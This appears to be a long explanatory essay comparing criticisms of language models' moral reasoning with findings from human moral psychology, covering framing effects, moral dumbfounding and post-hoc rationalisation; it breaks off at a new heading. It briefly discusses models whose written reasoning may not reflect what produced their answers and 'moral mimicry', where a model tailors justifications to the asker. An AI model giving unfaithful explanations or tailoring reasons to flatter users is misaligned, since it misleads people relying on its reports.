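# Do Criticisms of Machine Moral Reasoning Apply Equally to Human Moral Judgement?

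## The charge against machine moral reasoning and the reply that people fare no better

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice to many people. Researchers disagree about how the models arrive at this advice. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Moral reasoning is the process of reaching such a verdict through reasons based on the morally relevant features of a case. Critics say the models make moral judgements with little or no moral reasoning, and call them shallow. Defenders reply that psychologists have reported much the same failings in people for decades.

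On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong. In a typical case, a model clears the narrator of a post, but blames the same person when the post is rewritten in the third person and calls them "the main person". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 posts from the forum. Changing the point of view altered the verdict 24.3% of the time. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, altered it 7.5% of the time, which is mostly within the range by which a model's verdicts varied when it judged the same unedited post again.

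Some of those changes may be defensible, since a first-person account comes from an interested party and a careful reader might discount it. A result from Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) is harder to excuse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, they asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, over many pairs. In one set of pairs, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong. When the two options in each pair were swapped, physical harm fell to second from the bottom. Wasson and colleagues add in a footnote that people's moral choices also reverse with framing and order, which is the same reply that defenders of machine moral reasoning make.

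### What a language model does

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. It usually picks among the likely tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

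Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, the working they write out before a final answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, so although it reads like a record of reasoning, researchers have to find out whether it shows what led to the answer.

Wasson and colleagues point out that the goal of predicting tokens does not require a model to weigh the values at stake in a moral question. That is correct, but the goal does not rule out weighing them either, and a model might come to predict moral text well partly by learning to do so.

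### The five charges

Critics use the word "shallow" for several different complaints.

- Verdicts without reasoning. A model may return the verdict that people usually give without having reached it from the features of the case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and only 33 asked for a justification.
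- Reasons invented afterwards. A model may produce reasons that did not cause its verdict, which is post-hoc rationalisation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers the hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism": the training that makes models well behaved teaches them the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it.
- Sensitivity to wording. A verdict may change when someone rewords a case without changing its morally relevant facts (a framing effect) or presents the options in another order (an order effect). Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift answers, and Cheung and colleagues (2025) found a lean towards answering "no" however the question ran.
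- Sensitivity to irrelevant detail. A distractor is added material, often emotional, that has no moral bearing on the case. According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, work by Shaw and colleagues found that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even where the right answer is fairly clear.
- Incoherence across cases. Each verdict may look sensible alone while the set makes no sense together. Wasson and colleagues imagine a model that helps to choose a military target. It judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tanks, that destroying the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making the civilians watch. No ranking by wrongness fits all three answers, however good the justification for each.

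The evidence behind these charges is uneven. The survey by Snoswell and colleagues mainly concerns the tests. Almost all the papers gave models scenarios in which an author had already picked out the morally relevant facts, so a correct verdict was weak evidence that the model could have found those facts itself. The survey therefore leaves the first charge open.

Newer models can look steady when only the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a test in which three of them (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose between two courses of action in clinical cases. Paraphrasing the value-laden phrases flipped fewer than 9% of the choices on average, which the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the 3% that flipped on simple repetition. Flips rose sharply only when the rewording reversed the values themselves, for example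 by switching which treatment a patient preferred. This is consistent with the Reddit results, where surface edits also did little. Most of the instability there came from retelling the story and from changing how the question was asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three forms of instruction, and only 35.7% of model-scenario pairs gave the same verdict under all three.

### Moral performance and moral competence

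Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published the best-known version of the critics' worry in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

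Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which covers conduct as well as judgement. The definition from Haas and colleagues is more useful here because all five charges concern what produces a verdict.

The distinction between competence and performance goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of it on particular occasions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that researchers often invoke competence to explain performance in people, but regard that step as unsafe with models, because a good answer to a moral question does not show that the model has the understanding that would normally ground it.

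Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to testing for competence in a model.

The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text, which contains the standard dilemmas of moral philosophy and much of the commentary on them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) states that a language model's architecture does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) focuses on the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The first version calls for a test of the model's process, and the second for a test of its consistency. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial questions that no model can have encountered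 before.

Moral multidimensionality means that a moral verdict depends on many considerations at once, and that these change with context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A test therefore has to vary both relevant and irrelevant details, to see whether the verdict changes when the lie protects a party but not when only the weekday is different.

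Pluralism means that moral norms vary across cultures and domains, so no single answer key works everywhere. Haas and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be a global effort to build evaluations for particular cultures, since no test item, however clever, can remove the difficulty.

The definition of moral competence applies to people as well as machines. A person can also give the right answer for a bad reason or for no reason, and experiments are needed to find out how often people do so.

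### The parity argument

"People do that too" can be a way of changing the subject. It can also be an argument, and in that form it has four premises, with F standing for any one of the five failings:

1. Failing F is the ground for calling models shallow.
2. People show F to a comparable degree.
3. If F shows shallowness in one, it shows it in the other.
4. F does not make human judgement shallow.

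So F does not show that models are shallow.

This is the parity argument. If F showed that models are shallow, then by premise 3 it would show the same of people, who also have the failing. By premise 4 it does not, so F does not show that models are shallow. Premise 1 makes the conclusion matter, because a critic who based the charge on F now needs another ground for it.

The reply that people fare no better has to be argued separately for each failing, because it could succeed for framing effects and fail for incoherence. A general remark that people are irrational too would not settle either case.

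The claim that people fare no better has some well-known support. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) summarises work in psychology, associated above all with Jonathan Haidt, according to which people mostly reach moral verdicts by intuition and then find reasons to justify them. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) cites the trolley problem, in which people's willingness to sacrifice one person to save five depends on whether they must push that person onto the tracks themselves. The trolley example is weaker support than it looks, because pushing someone is a different act from diverting a trolley, and several moral theories treat the difference as relevant. People may therefore be responding to the facts of the case rather than its wording.

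### Three ways to resist it

A critic can deny premise 2 and hold that people show the failing less often or less severely. Testing this claim requires measurements of both people and models, and most of the figures above come from models alone. The critic has the most evidence on incoherence. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that human moral judgements satisfy transitivity, the condition that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. In their own tests, the models often failed to show a stable ranking. But the methods differ, since studies of people estimate preferences from repeated choices, while Wasson and colleagues read the models' preferences from the probabilities of the first token, before any chain of thought.

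People and models can also share a failing but show it in different patterns. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models, like people, apply a double standard in which they use statistical information about groups in their own estimates but condemn others for making the same inference. It also reports that the models were much more categorical and rule-based than people. Whether the two share the failing to "a comparable degree" depends on whether the critic objects to the double standard or to its rigidity.

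A critic who denies premise 3 can accept the findings about humans but dispute what they imply. The same failing may have different causes in people and machines. If a person's verdict changes with the wording, tiredness or limited memory may have disturbed a working capacity for moral reasoning, whereas a model whose verdict changes in the same way may lack that capacity. The facsimile problem makes this objection appealing. But the critic has to show that the causes differ, because assuming it would be anthropocentric bias, the habit of dismissing a capacity in a machine because it differs from the human form or falls short of a standard that people also fail to meet.

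In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers a related complaint, that requiring coherence of AI holds it to a standard people rarely meet. He replies that institutions and other people keep an incoherent person in check, and that human limits should not cap what we ask of machines. Both points may be right without affecting the parity argument, because we can require more coherence of a model than of a person without claiming that the model's reasoning is shallower.

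The remaining option is to deny premise 4 and call both human and machine moral reasoning shallow. Someone who reads the psychology as showing that people's moral reasons mostly don't produce their judgements can keep every charge against the models and extend it to people. But the models' shallowness was supposed to be a reason for preferring human judgement, and on this view it no longer is one.

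Even if all four premises hold, the parity argument only removes an objection. If good and bad drivers alike fail a driving test, failing it doesn't show whether a candidate drives well. Showing that models reason well takes separate evidence, and Zhu and Lazar offer some. They asked models to write marking guides for moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had already written guides. The guides from three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. Those from four much smaller models, one with only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), covered 81% to 86%. Yet when the small models had to analyse the dilemmas directly, they scored below 60% against the philosophers' guides. Even quite weak systems seem able to list the considerations that matter in a case, but that doesn't show how well any of the models can weigh those considerations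 against each other.

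## Verdicts reached by intuition, and people who cannot defend them

The first of the five charges is that language models give verdicts without reasoning their way to them. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, made much the same claim about people. The paper opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together who decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and agree not to do it again, and they feel closer afterwards.

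Most people who hear the story immediately say that what the pair did was wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They predict emotional harm, although the story rules it out. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Keeping a moral verdict while admitting that you cannot give a reason for it is called moral dumbfounding.

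If people often judge like this, they share the failing that critics find in models, as the parity argument requires. But the story involves two claims, that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and that they cannot defend those verdicts. The claims are separate because a person could reach a verdict instantly and still defend it well.

### Kohlberg's rationalism

Haidt was arguing against the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed children and adults about moral dilemmas. In the best known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted people's answers into six stages according to how they handled the conflict. Children begin by judging an act by its consequences for themselves. As they learn to see a situation from other people's position, they progress to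 reasoning from social conventions, and some later reason from principles they can use to criticise those conventions.

Kohlberg held that people reach moral verdicts through conscious reasoning in ordinary moral language, though sympathy and other feelings may contribute. If he was right, people should usually be able to say why they reached a verdict.

Haidt doubted that interviews could show that people reason their way to moral verdicts. An interviewer who challenges every answer (what if Heinz didn't love his wife?) forces people to think slowly and in words, so the method may create the reasoning it records. He also warned against inferring cause from correlation. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion. A rationalist will say that the belief led to the verdict, but a gut feeling against abortion might equally have come first and led to the belief.

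### The social intuitionist model

Haidt defined a moral intuition as a moral verdict that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence. His social intuitionist model has six links.

1. Intuitive judgement. A person sees or hears about an event, has an intuition, and reaches a verdict without effort.
2. Post-hoc reasoning. The person then searches for arguments that support the verdict.
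3. Reasoned persuasion. The person puts those arguments to someone else. Haidt thought that they succeed, when they succeed at all, by setting off a new intuition in the listener and not by force of logic.
4. Social persuasion. The mere fact that friends or allies hold a verdict shifts a person's own, even if they offer no argument.
5. Reasoned judgement. A person reasons to a verdict that overrides the first intuition. Haidt expected this to be rare, and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. A strong intuition may persist underneath the verdict that the person states.
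6. Private reflection. While thinking a case over, a person imagines someone else's position and has a second intuition that conflicts with the first. The person may follow the stronger one or choose between them by applying a rule.

Haidt thought that the first four links account for most moral judgement. Suppose a friend tells you that a man called Robert mistreated her. You will probably take her side without asking why he did it, which is an example of the fourth link. If Robert is also your friend, you and she may argue, each trying to make his conduct look better or worse to the other. This is an example of the third link. Your views will probably move closer together if one of you started without a strong feeling. Two people with strong opposing intuitions about abortion probably won't move closer, and the argument may drive them further apart.

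Haidt thought that moral reasoning affects verdicts mainly through other people. Summaries tend to omit this when they say only that people judge first and justify afterwards. A researcher who tests one person alone against one language model leaves out the part of the process where, on Haidt's account, most of the useful reasoning happens.

Haidt was describing how people make moral judgements, not how they should. He offered his model only as a plausible alternative to rationalism, partly because much of his evidence came from research on topics other than morality.

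### Greene's dual-process theory

*"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (McHugh, 2018) credits Joshua Greene with the earliest explicitly dual-process theory of moral judgement. Such a theory explains verdicts by two kinds of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and controlled.

Greene applied the idea to the trolley problem. The thought of pushing someone onto the tracks sets off an automatic emotional reaction, and most people refuse to do it. Diverting the trolley provokes a much weaker reaction, so people are more willing to count the lives saved. On Greene's account, automatic reactions tend to support forbidding an act whatever its benefits, while controlled reasoning tends to support choosing the best outcome.

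Haidt also accepted that there are two kinds of thinking, but he thought private reasoning played only a small part in producing verdicts. In Greene's theory, such reasoning regularly overrides intuition. The two theories therefore disagree about how often people reason their way to a verdict on their own, and dumbfounding seemed to support Haidt's view.

### The original dumbfounding study

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, write that a central motivation for the intuitionist challenge to Kohlberg is that people cannot give a rational basis for many of their strong moral convictions. But for years the direct evidence for this inability, known as moral dumbfounding, came from one small study that was never peer reviewed. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) issued the study, *Moral dumbfounding*, as a departmental report at Lund University, and it also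 circulates as an unpublished manuscript with Haidt as first author. Later accounts differ on whether the final sample was 30 or 31 University of Virginia undergraduates.

Of the five tasks, Heinz's dilemma served as the comparison, because the researchers expected it to encourage reasoning. Two others were stories about shocking acts that the researchers had written to be harmless. One was the story of Julie and Mark, and the other was about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a body donated to the laboratory where she works. The last two tasks were provocative but non-moral. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice and asked the participant to drink it. In the other, participants could earn two dollars by signing and then ripping up a paper that sold their soul to the experimenter. The paper included a note that the contract was not binding.

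The interviewer asked for a verdict and noted the reasons, then played devil's advocate. He would tell a participant who condemned Julie and Mark that the pair had done no harm and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. After each task, participants rated their confusion, irritation and confidence, and how much they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling.

At the start, 20% of participants said that the incest between Julie and Mark was OK, and by the end 32% did. Participants made the fewest unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!", about the Heinz dilemma, and significantly more about incest. They also said more often that they could not explain themselves when discussing incest, cannibalism and the soul contract than when discussing Heinz.

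The remaining 68% is the proportion who still condemned the siblings. Critics have taken it as the study's estimate of dumbfounding, but someone who keeps a verdict and believes they have a good reason for it is not dumbfounded. McHugh points out that Björklund and colleagues never said how many participants they classed as dumbfounded. The difference between the tasks is therefore the more useful finding, though it comes from only about 30 people.

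### Participants who did not believe the story

The story shows judgement without reasons only if participants accept that nobody came to harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most participants did not accept this, and ran three studies with American undergraduates.

The first study asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. They found it believable that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the sex would leave the relationship unaffected (25) or have no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20).

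In the second study, 28 students had an interview modelled on the original, and 21 of them condemned the siblings. Before the interviewer argued back, these students picked an average of two reasons each from a list of possible harms. Afterwards they picked almost none, and none of them changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

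Although that looks like strong dumbfounding, all 21 still said, when asked what they believed, that they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most explained that they had withdrawn them because they felt pressed or assumed they had to answer as though no harm were possible.

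In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reasons for their verdict. Over a semester, 53 students judged the story and were separately asked whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong when it harms nobody, and whether they believed Julie and Mark's act was harmless. Fourteen accepted both that the act was harmless and that such harmless acts are acceptable, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict but could not reconcile it with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2%.

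The second study seriously undermines the original interview method, because it shows that people can say they have no reason while still holding one. The 2% figure is less secure, because Royzman and colleagues removed everyone who held a belief that could support the verdict, whether or not the belief had produced it. They acknowledge that people may infer harm because they have already decided that an act is wrong, but argue that a person who sincerely believes in the harm has a reason either way. That is fair if the question is whether people have reasons, but it does not settle whether those reasons led them to the verdict, which is what Haidt denied.

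*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture slides, adds that Royzman and colleagues left out the Heinz dilemma. They could estimate how often people are dumbfounded by incest, but could not test whether dumbfounding happens more with some cases than others.

### Risk as an unstated reason

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people who accept that an act harmed nobody still have a reason to condemn it if it was risky. We condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because the driver could have killed someone. Julie and Mark could not know in advance that all would be well, so participants who are told that no harm followed can still object that the two took a risk.

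Stanley and colleagues tested this in four online experiments. In the first, 238 people rated how likely harm had been and how wrong the act was. The two ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.64 for Julie and Mark and 0.42 for the cannibalism story. The researchers had made Julie and Mark first cousins to get a wider spread of verdicts. The second and third experiments found the same pattern and also measured emotions. In the fourth, 636 people read one of the two stories, then read either three ways things could have gone badly or three neutral ways they could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale for the cousins' act, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibalism.

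These effects are small, and they show that a reminder of risk can make a verdict harsher, not that risk led to the verdict people would have given without the reminder. Disgust was also more closely related to the verdicts than perceived risk was in five of the six stories for which the researchers measured both. The experiments did not measure dumbfounding itself, because nobody had to defend a verdict. Stanley and colleagues do establish that participants had a sensible reason available that fits the story as written. A person who cannot state such a reason when questioned may still have been responding to it.

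### Stricter definitions and lower rates

Researchers disagree about dumbfounding partly because they have no agreed way to measure it. McHugh argues that dumbfounding is essentially keeping a verdict without supporting reasons, and that stubbornness and puzzlement are consequences of this. He identifies two signs that researchers can count: admitting to having no reason, and giving an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong" instead. The second sign is open to dispute because Royzman and colleagues found that students who said such things could usually expand them into a rule when asked.

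In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) looked for two signs of dumbfounding, admissions of having no reason and unsupported declarations, first in interviews and then in computer tasks. In the final task, participants could select an explicit admission of having no reason, and 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample did so. Including unsupported declarations in their written answers raised the figures to 32% and 24%.

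| Study | Participants | What counts as dumbfounding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | 30 or 31 students | Not approving of the siblings' act by the end (the critics' estimate) | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | 21 students who condemned the siblings | Choosing "no strong reason" but feeling it is wrong | 71% |
| Royzman and colleagues, over a semester | 53 students | Condemning the act with no belief to support the verdict, and not resolving the conflict | 2% |
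| McHugh and colleagues, college sample | Students | Admitting to no reason (or also "it's just wrong") | 20% (32%) |
| McHugh and colleagues, online sample | Online participants | Admitting to no reason (or also "it's just wrong") | 16% (24%) |

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, a later reply to Royzman's filter, McHugh, McGann and colleagues argued that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it is weak evidence that the reason guided the verdict. In their view, a person whose verdict rests on harm should also mention harm unprompted and apply the same principle to other cases. Few participants met all these conditions, and when the researchers excluded only those who did, dumbfounding reappeared.

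This is a better filter, but it may be too demanding. People apply principles unevenly and explain themselves badly even when the principles matter to them. Someone who worries about the harm in incest but not in boxing may be inconsistent, or may have an exception in mind that the questions did not cover.

Stanley and colleagues report that in a study by Haidt and Hersh, the share of people who were dumbfounded ranged from 7% to 60%, depending on the story and on political orientation. Haidt notes in a list of publications that conservatives were more likely to be dumbfounded than liberals, and that the two groups differed most about homosexuality and much less about consensual incest. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh and other colleagues report dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples and in one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Cannibalism, rather than incest, produced the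 most dumbfounding in the Chinese sample, and pushing a man in front of a trolley produced the most in the other two.

In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015) propose a different explanation for silence about incest. They draw on long fieldwork in Madagascar, where people say that incest makes crops fail and canoes overturn. When asked why, villagers gave many answers that restated the taboo and satisfied nobody. Astuti and Bloch suggest that incest seems to threaten kinship as a whole, and with it the idea that any rule is binding, which is hard to put into words. They did not test this hypothesis experimentally. If they are right, some people are dumbfounded because too much depends on the verdict, rather than because nothing supports it.

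The studies suggest that dumbfounding is real but much less common than the early accounts implied. When researchers ask people plainly whether they have a reason, most do not admit to lacking one. The researchers also chose shocking stories that leave out the usual reasons, so the stories tell us little about how people judge a broken promise or a quarrel over rent.

### People who reason their way to a verdict

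The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt in 2003, in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*. They accepted that many moral verdicts come quickly, but argued that earlier reasoning can shape the intuitions behind them. A person can decide to look at a situation from someone else's point of view, or to seek out some experiences and avoid others, and will later react differently without further thought. They also argued that people deliberate a good deal over dilemmas in their own lives, even if they don't over a story about strangers.

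In his reply, *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks*, Haidt accepted that people can do these things but maintained that they rarely do them in everyday moral life. He had already allowed for private reasoning in the fifth and sixth links of his model, and had said it may be common among philosophers. The remaining disagreement is about how often people reason this way, which is hard to settle with a handful of unusual stories.

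There is experimental evidence that deliberation can change a verdict. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) had some participants solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer before judging moral dilemmas. Among these participants, those who had reflected more on the puzzles more often favoured saving the greater number.

Their second experiment again concerned consensual incest between adult siblings. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument in its defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which the siblings had already ruled out by using contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants could answer at once, while others had to wait and think. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among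 those who had time to think.

Under the right conditions, then, good reasons did affect judgements of a case that Haidt had used to show that reasons make no difference. The result does not refute the social intuitionist model, since the argument came from someone else, as in the model's third link. But Haidt expected arguments to persuade by triggering feelings, and it is not obvious why people would need extra time to tell a good argument from a bad one by feeling. The need for extra time is simpler to explain if they were reasoning.

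### What intuition could mean for a language model

Haidt's definitions are hard to apply to machines. He defined intuition by what appears in consciousness, and moral reasoning as a conscious activity, so a model without consciousness could do neither, however it reached its verdicts. If a critic relied on these definitions, the criticism would be true by definition. It is more useful to ask whether a verdict depends on reasons drawn from the case, a question that does not involve consciousness.

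In a language model, the nearest practical equivalent to the difference between intuition and deliberation is the difference between answering at once and answering after a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the model does more computation before it gives a verdict, and the considerations it has already written out can affect that verdict.

Critics already cite the incoherence that Wasson and colleagues found in models' immediate verdicts. That incoherence may or may not persist when the same models work through each comparison, just as a person's snap reactions may be less orderly than their considered views.

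A model's immediate answer is only loosely comparable to human intuition, because the model's many layers of computation may combine several considerations without leaving a written trace. Even a long chain of thought may only add justification to a verdict the model would have given anyway.

Language models don't fit neatly into either of the two systems in Haidt's table. He described intuition as pattern matching that runs in parallel and depends on a particular brain and body. He described reasoning as proceeding one step at a time, and thought it could run on any rule-following organism or machine. Language models match patterns in parallel, as intuition does, but they have no body and also write out arguments step by step. No single one of these features is enough to classify them as intuitive or reasoning systems.

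### Reasons that come too easily

There seems to be no published test of moral dumbfounding in language models. One could adapt the original interview by asking a model for a verdict, arguing against each reason it gives, and recording whether it keeps the verdict and admits that it has no reason left. The story of Julie and Mark would be a poor choice because of the facsimile problem, since a model that mentioned the risk of harm might be repeating the critics. Dumbfounding requires keeping the verdict, so a model that dropped its verdict under pressure would not count as dumbfounded.

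Such a test might also find very little, because models can usually give reasons for their verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral justifications and advice as comparable to, or better than, those of professional ethicists. It also cites work on "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If a model's reasons change with the questioner, its fluency is weak evidence of what it relied on to reach a verdict.

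*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* used Kohlberg's stages to classify the moral explanations of 13 models, which mostly fell in the two highest stages, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. The models also varied far less from one dilemma to the next than people do, and some gave a high-stage justification for an action that the researchers placed at a low stage.

The models' high scores are weak evidence of good reasoning, because Kohlberg assigned stages based on what people said, and a model can learn to imitate the language of the highest stages. The mismatch between the models' justifications and their choices is potentially more serious, but only if a choice can be assigned a stage. Kohlberg allowed that people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, because he assigned stages based on their reasons.

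So the charge of judging without reasoning takes a different form against models. Someone who runs out of reasons but keeps the verdict has revealed that it did not depend on the reasons they offered. We don't get that evidence from a model that can always produce another reason. If it could defend the opposite verdict just as well, we can't learn from its defence why it chose this one. People can do the same, and Haidt compared the ordinary moral reasoner to a lawyer building a case. But having plenty of reasons doesn't prove bad faith in a person or a model, since anyone who had thought carefully about a case would have plenty too.

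## Reasons given after the verdict

The second charge against language models is that they invent their reasons after reaching a verdict. If having plenty of reasons proves nothing, researchers need another way to find out which of them, if any, produced the verdict. Critics often call invented reasons "post hoc", which can mean three separate complaints: that a reason came later than the verdict, that it did not cause the verdict, or that it is a bad reason.

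Each complaint can be true without the others. Suppose Amira hears that her brother found a wallet and kept the money, and she says he did wrong.

- Late. Amira condemns him at once. An hour later a friend asks why, and she says that the owner's address was in the wallet. She had noticed this when she heard the story, and would have excused her brother if there had been no address. Her reason is a good one and it produced her verdict, although she only stated it later.
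- Not a cause. Amira mentions the address first and then condemns him. But she has been angry with him all week and would have condemned him anyway. Her reason is good and came before the verdict, but made no difference to it.
- Bad. Amira reasons that her brother was born in November, that people born in November are dishonest, and that he therefore did wrong. Her reason came first and led to the verdict, but it is worthless.

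The criticism of models is mainly about what caused their verdicts. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the verdict, so Amira's remark about November is faithful, even if it is silly. To detect post-hoc rationalisation, a researcher has to find out what produced the verdict and compare that with the explanation. The usual method is to change one feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes.

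### What people can report about their own judgements

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people's explanations often fail this comparison. In their best-known study, shoppers picked the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

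Nisbett and Wilson also drew on experiments by other psychologists. In one, students wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by looking for a plausible cause, much as an observer would. These explanations are often right, because the real cause is often plausible and easy to notice. They can be wrong when it is neither, as when an item's position on a table affects whether people choose it. On this account, an explanation can be a guess made after the event and still be faithful to the real cause.

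Some philosophers and psychologists think the stocking study shows less than this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study confuses a mental process with the causes of that process. A shopper might accurately report having compared the fabrics without knowing that position had biased the comparison. That is a fair defence of introspection, but the shopper's explanation is still not faithful, because it omits something that helped produce the choice.

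### Three moral principles

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, applied the same kind of comparison to moral verdicts rather than stockings. They asked 332 people on a website to rate harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, so the researchers could see which differences changed the ratings.

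In one scenario, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a man called Evan pulls a lever that drops someone off a footbridge so that the body will slow the boxcar. The researchers compared Evan with three other men to test three principles.

- The action principle, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the person falling, but does not.
- The intention principle, that harm used as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, knowing that the lever will also drop someone in front of it.
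- The contact principle, that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Frank pushes the person off the bridge by hand.

On average, participants' ratings followed all three principles, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs of scenarios. Participants whose own ratings had followed a principle then saw the two scenarios side by side and explained why they had rated them differently. A justification could fall into more than one row of this table.

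| What the justification contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A proposed reason that could not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Uncertainty, or an admission of having no justification | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the two cases differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| An assumed fact or a claimed mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

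Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third could account for verdicts that followed the intention principle. People could often name the contact principle but were reluctant to endorse it. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, then added that "that view is hard to justify now". This participant seems to have explained the verdict faithfully and, on reflection, judged the reason to be bad.

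The other 68% of explanations for intention were not all invented, since many participants said they did not know why they had answered as they did, or took the distinction back. The better evidence of invention is in the last row, which includes people who said they had clicked the wrong button or who assumed that a harm would not happen when the scenario said it would. Some of them may really have misclicked. But Cushman and colleagues found that such explanations followed 9% of the intention and contact pairs that participants had judged and only 5% of the action pairs, and random slips should have been equally common in all three.

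The 81% for action also does not show that people had consciously applied the principle, since they could have worked it out when the researchers asked. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

### People who defended the opposite view

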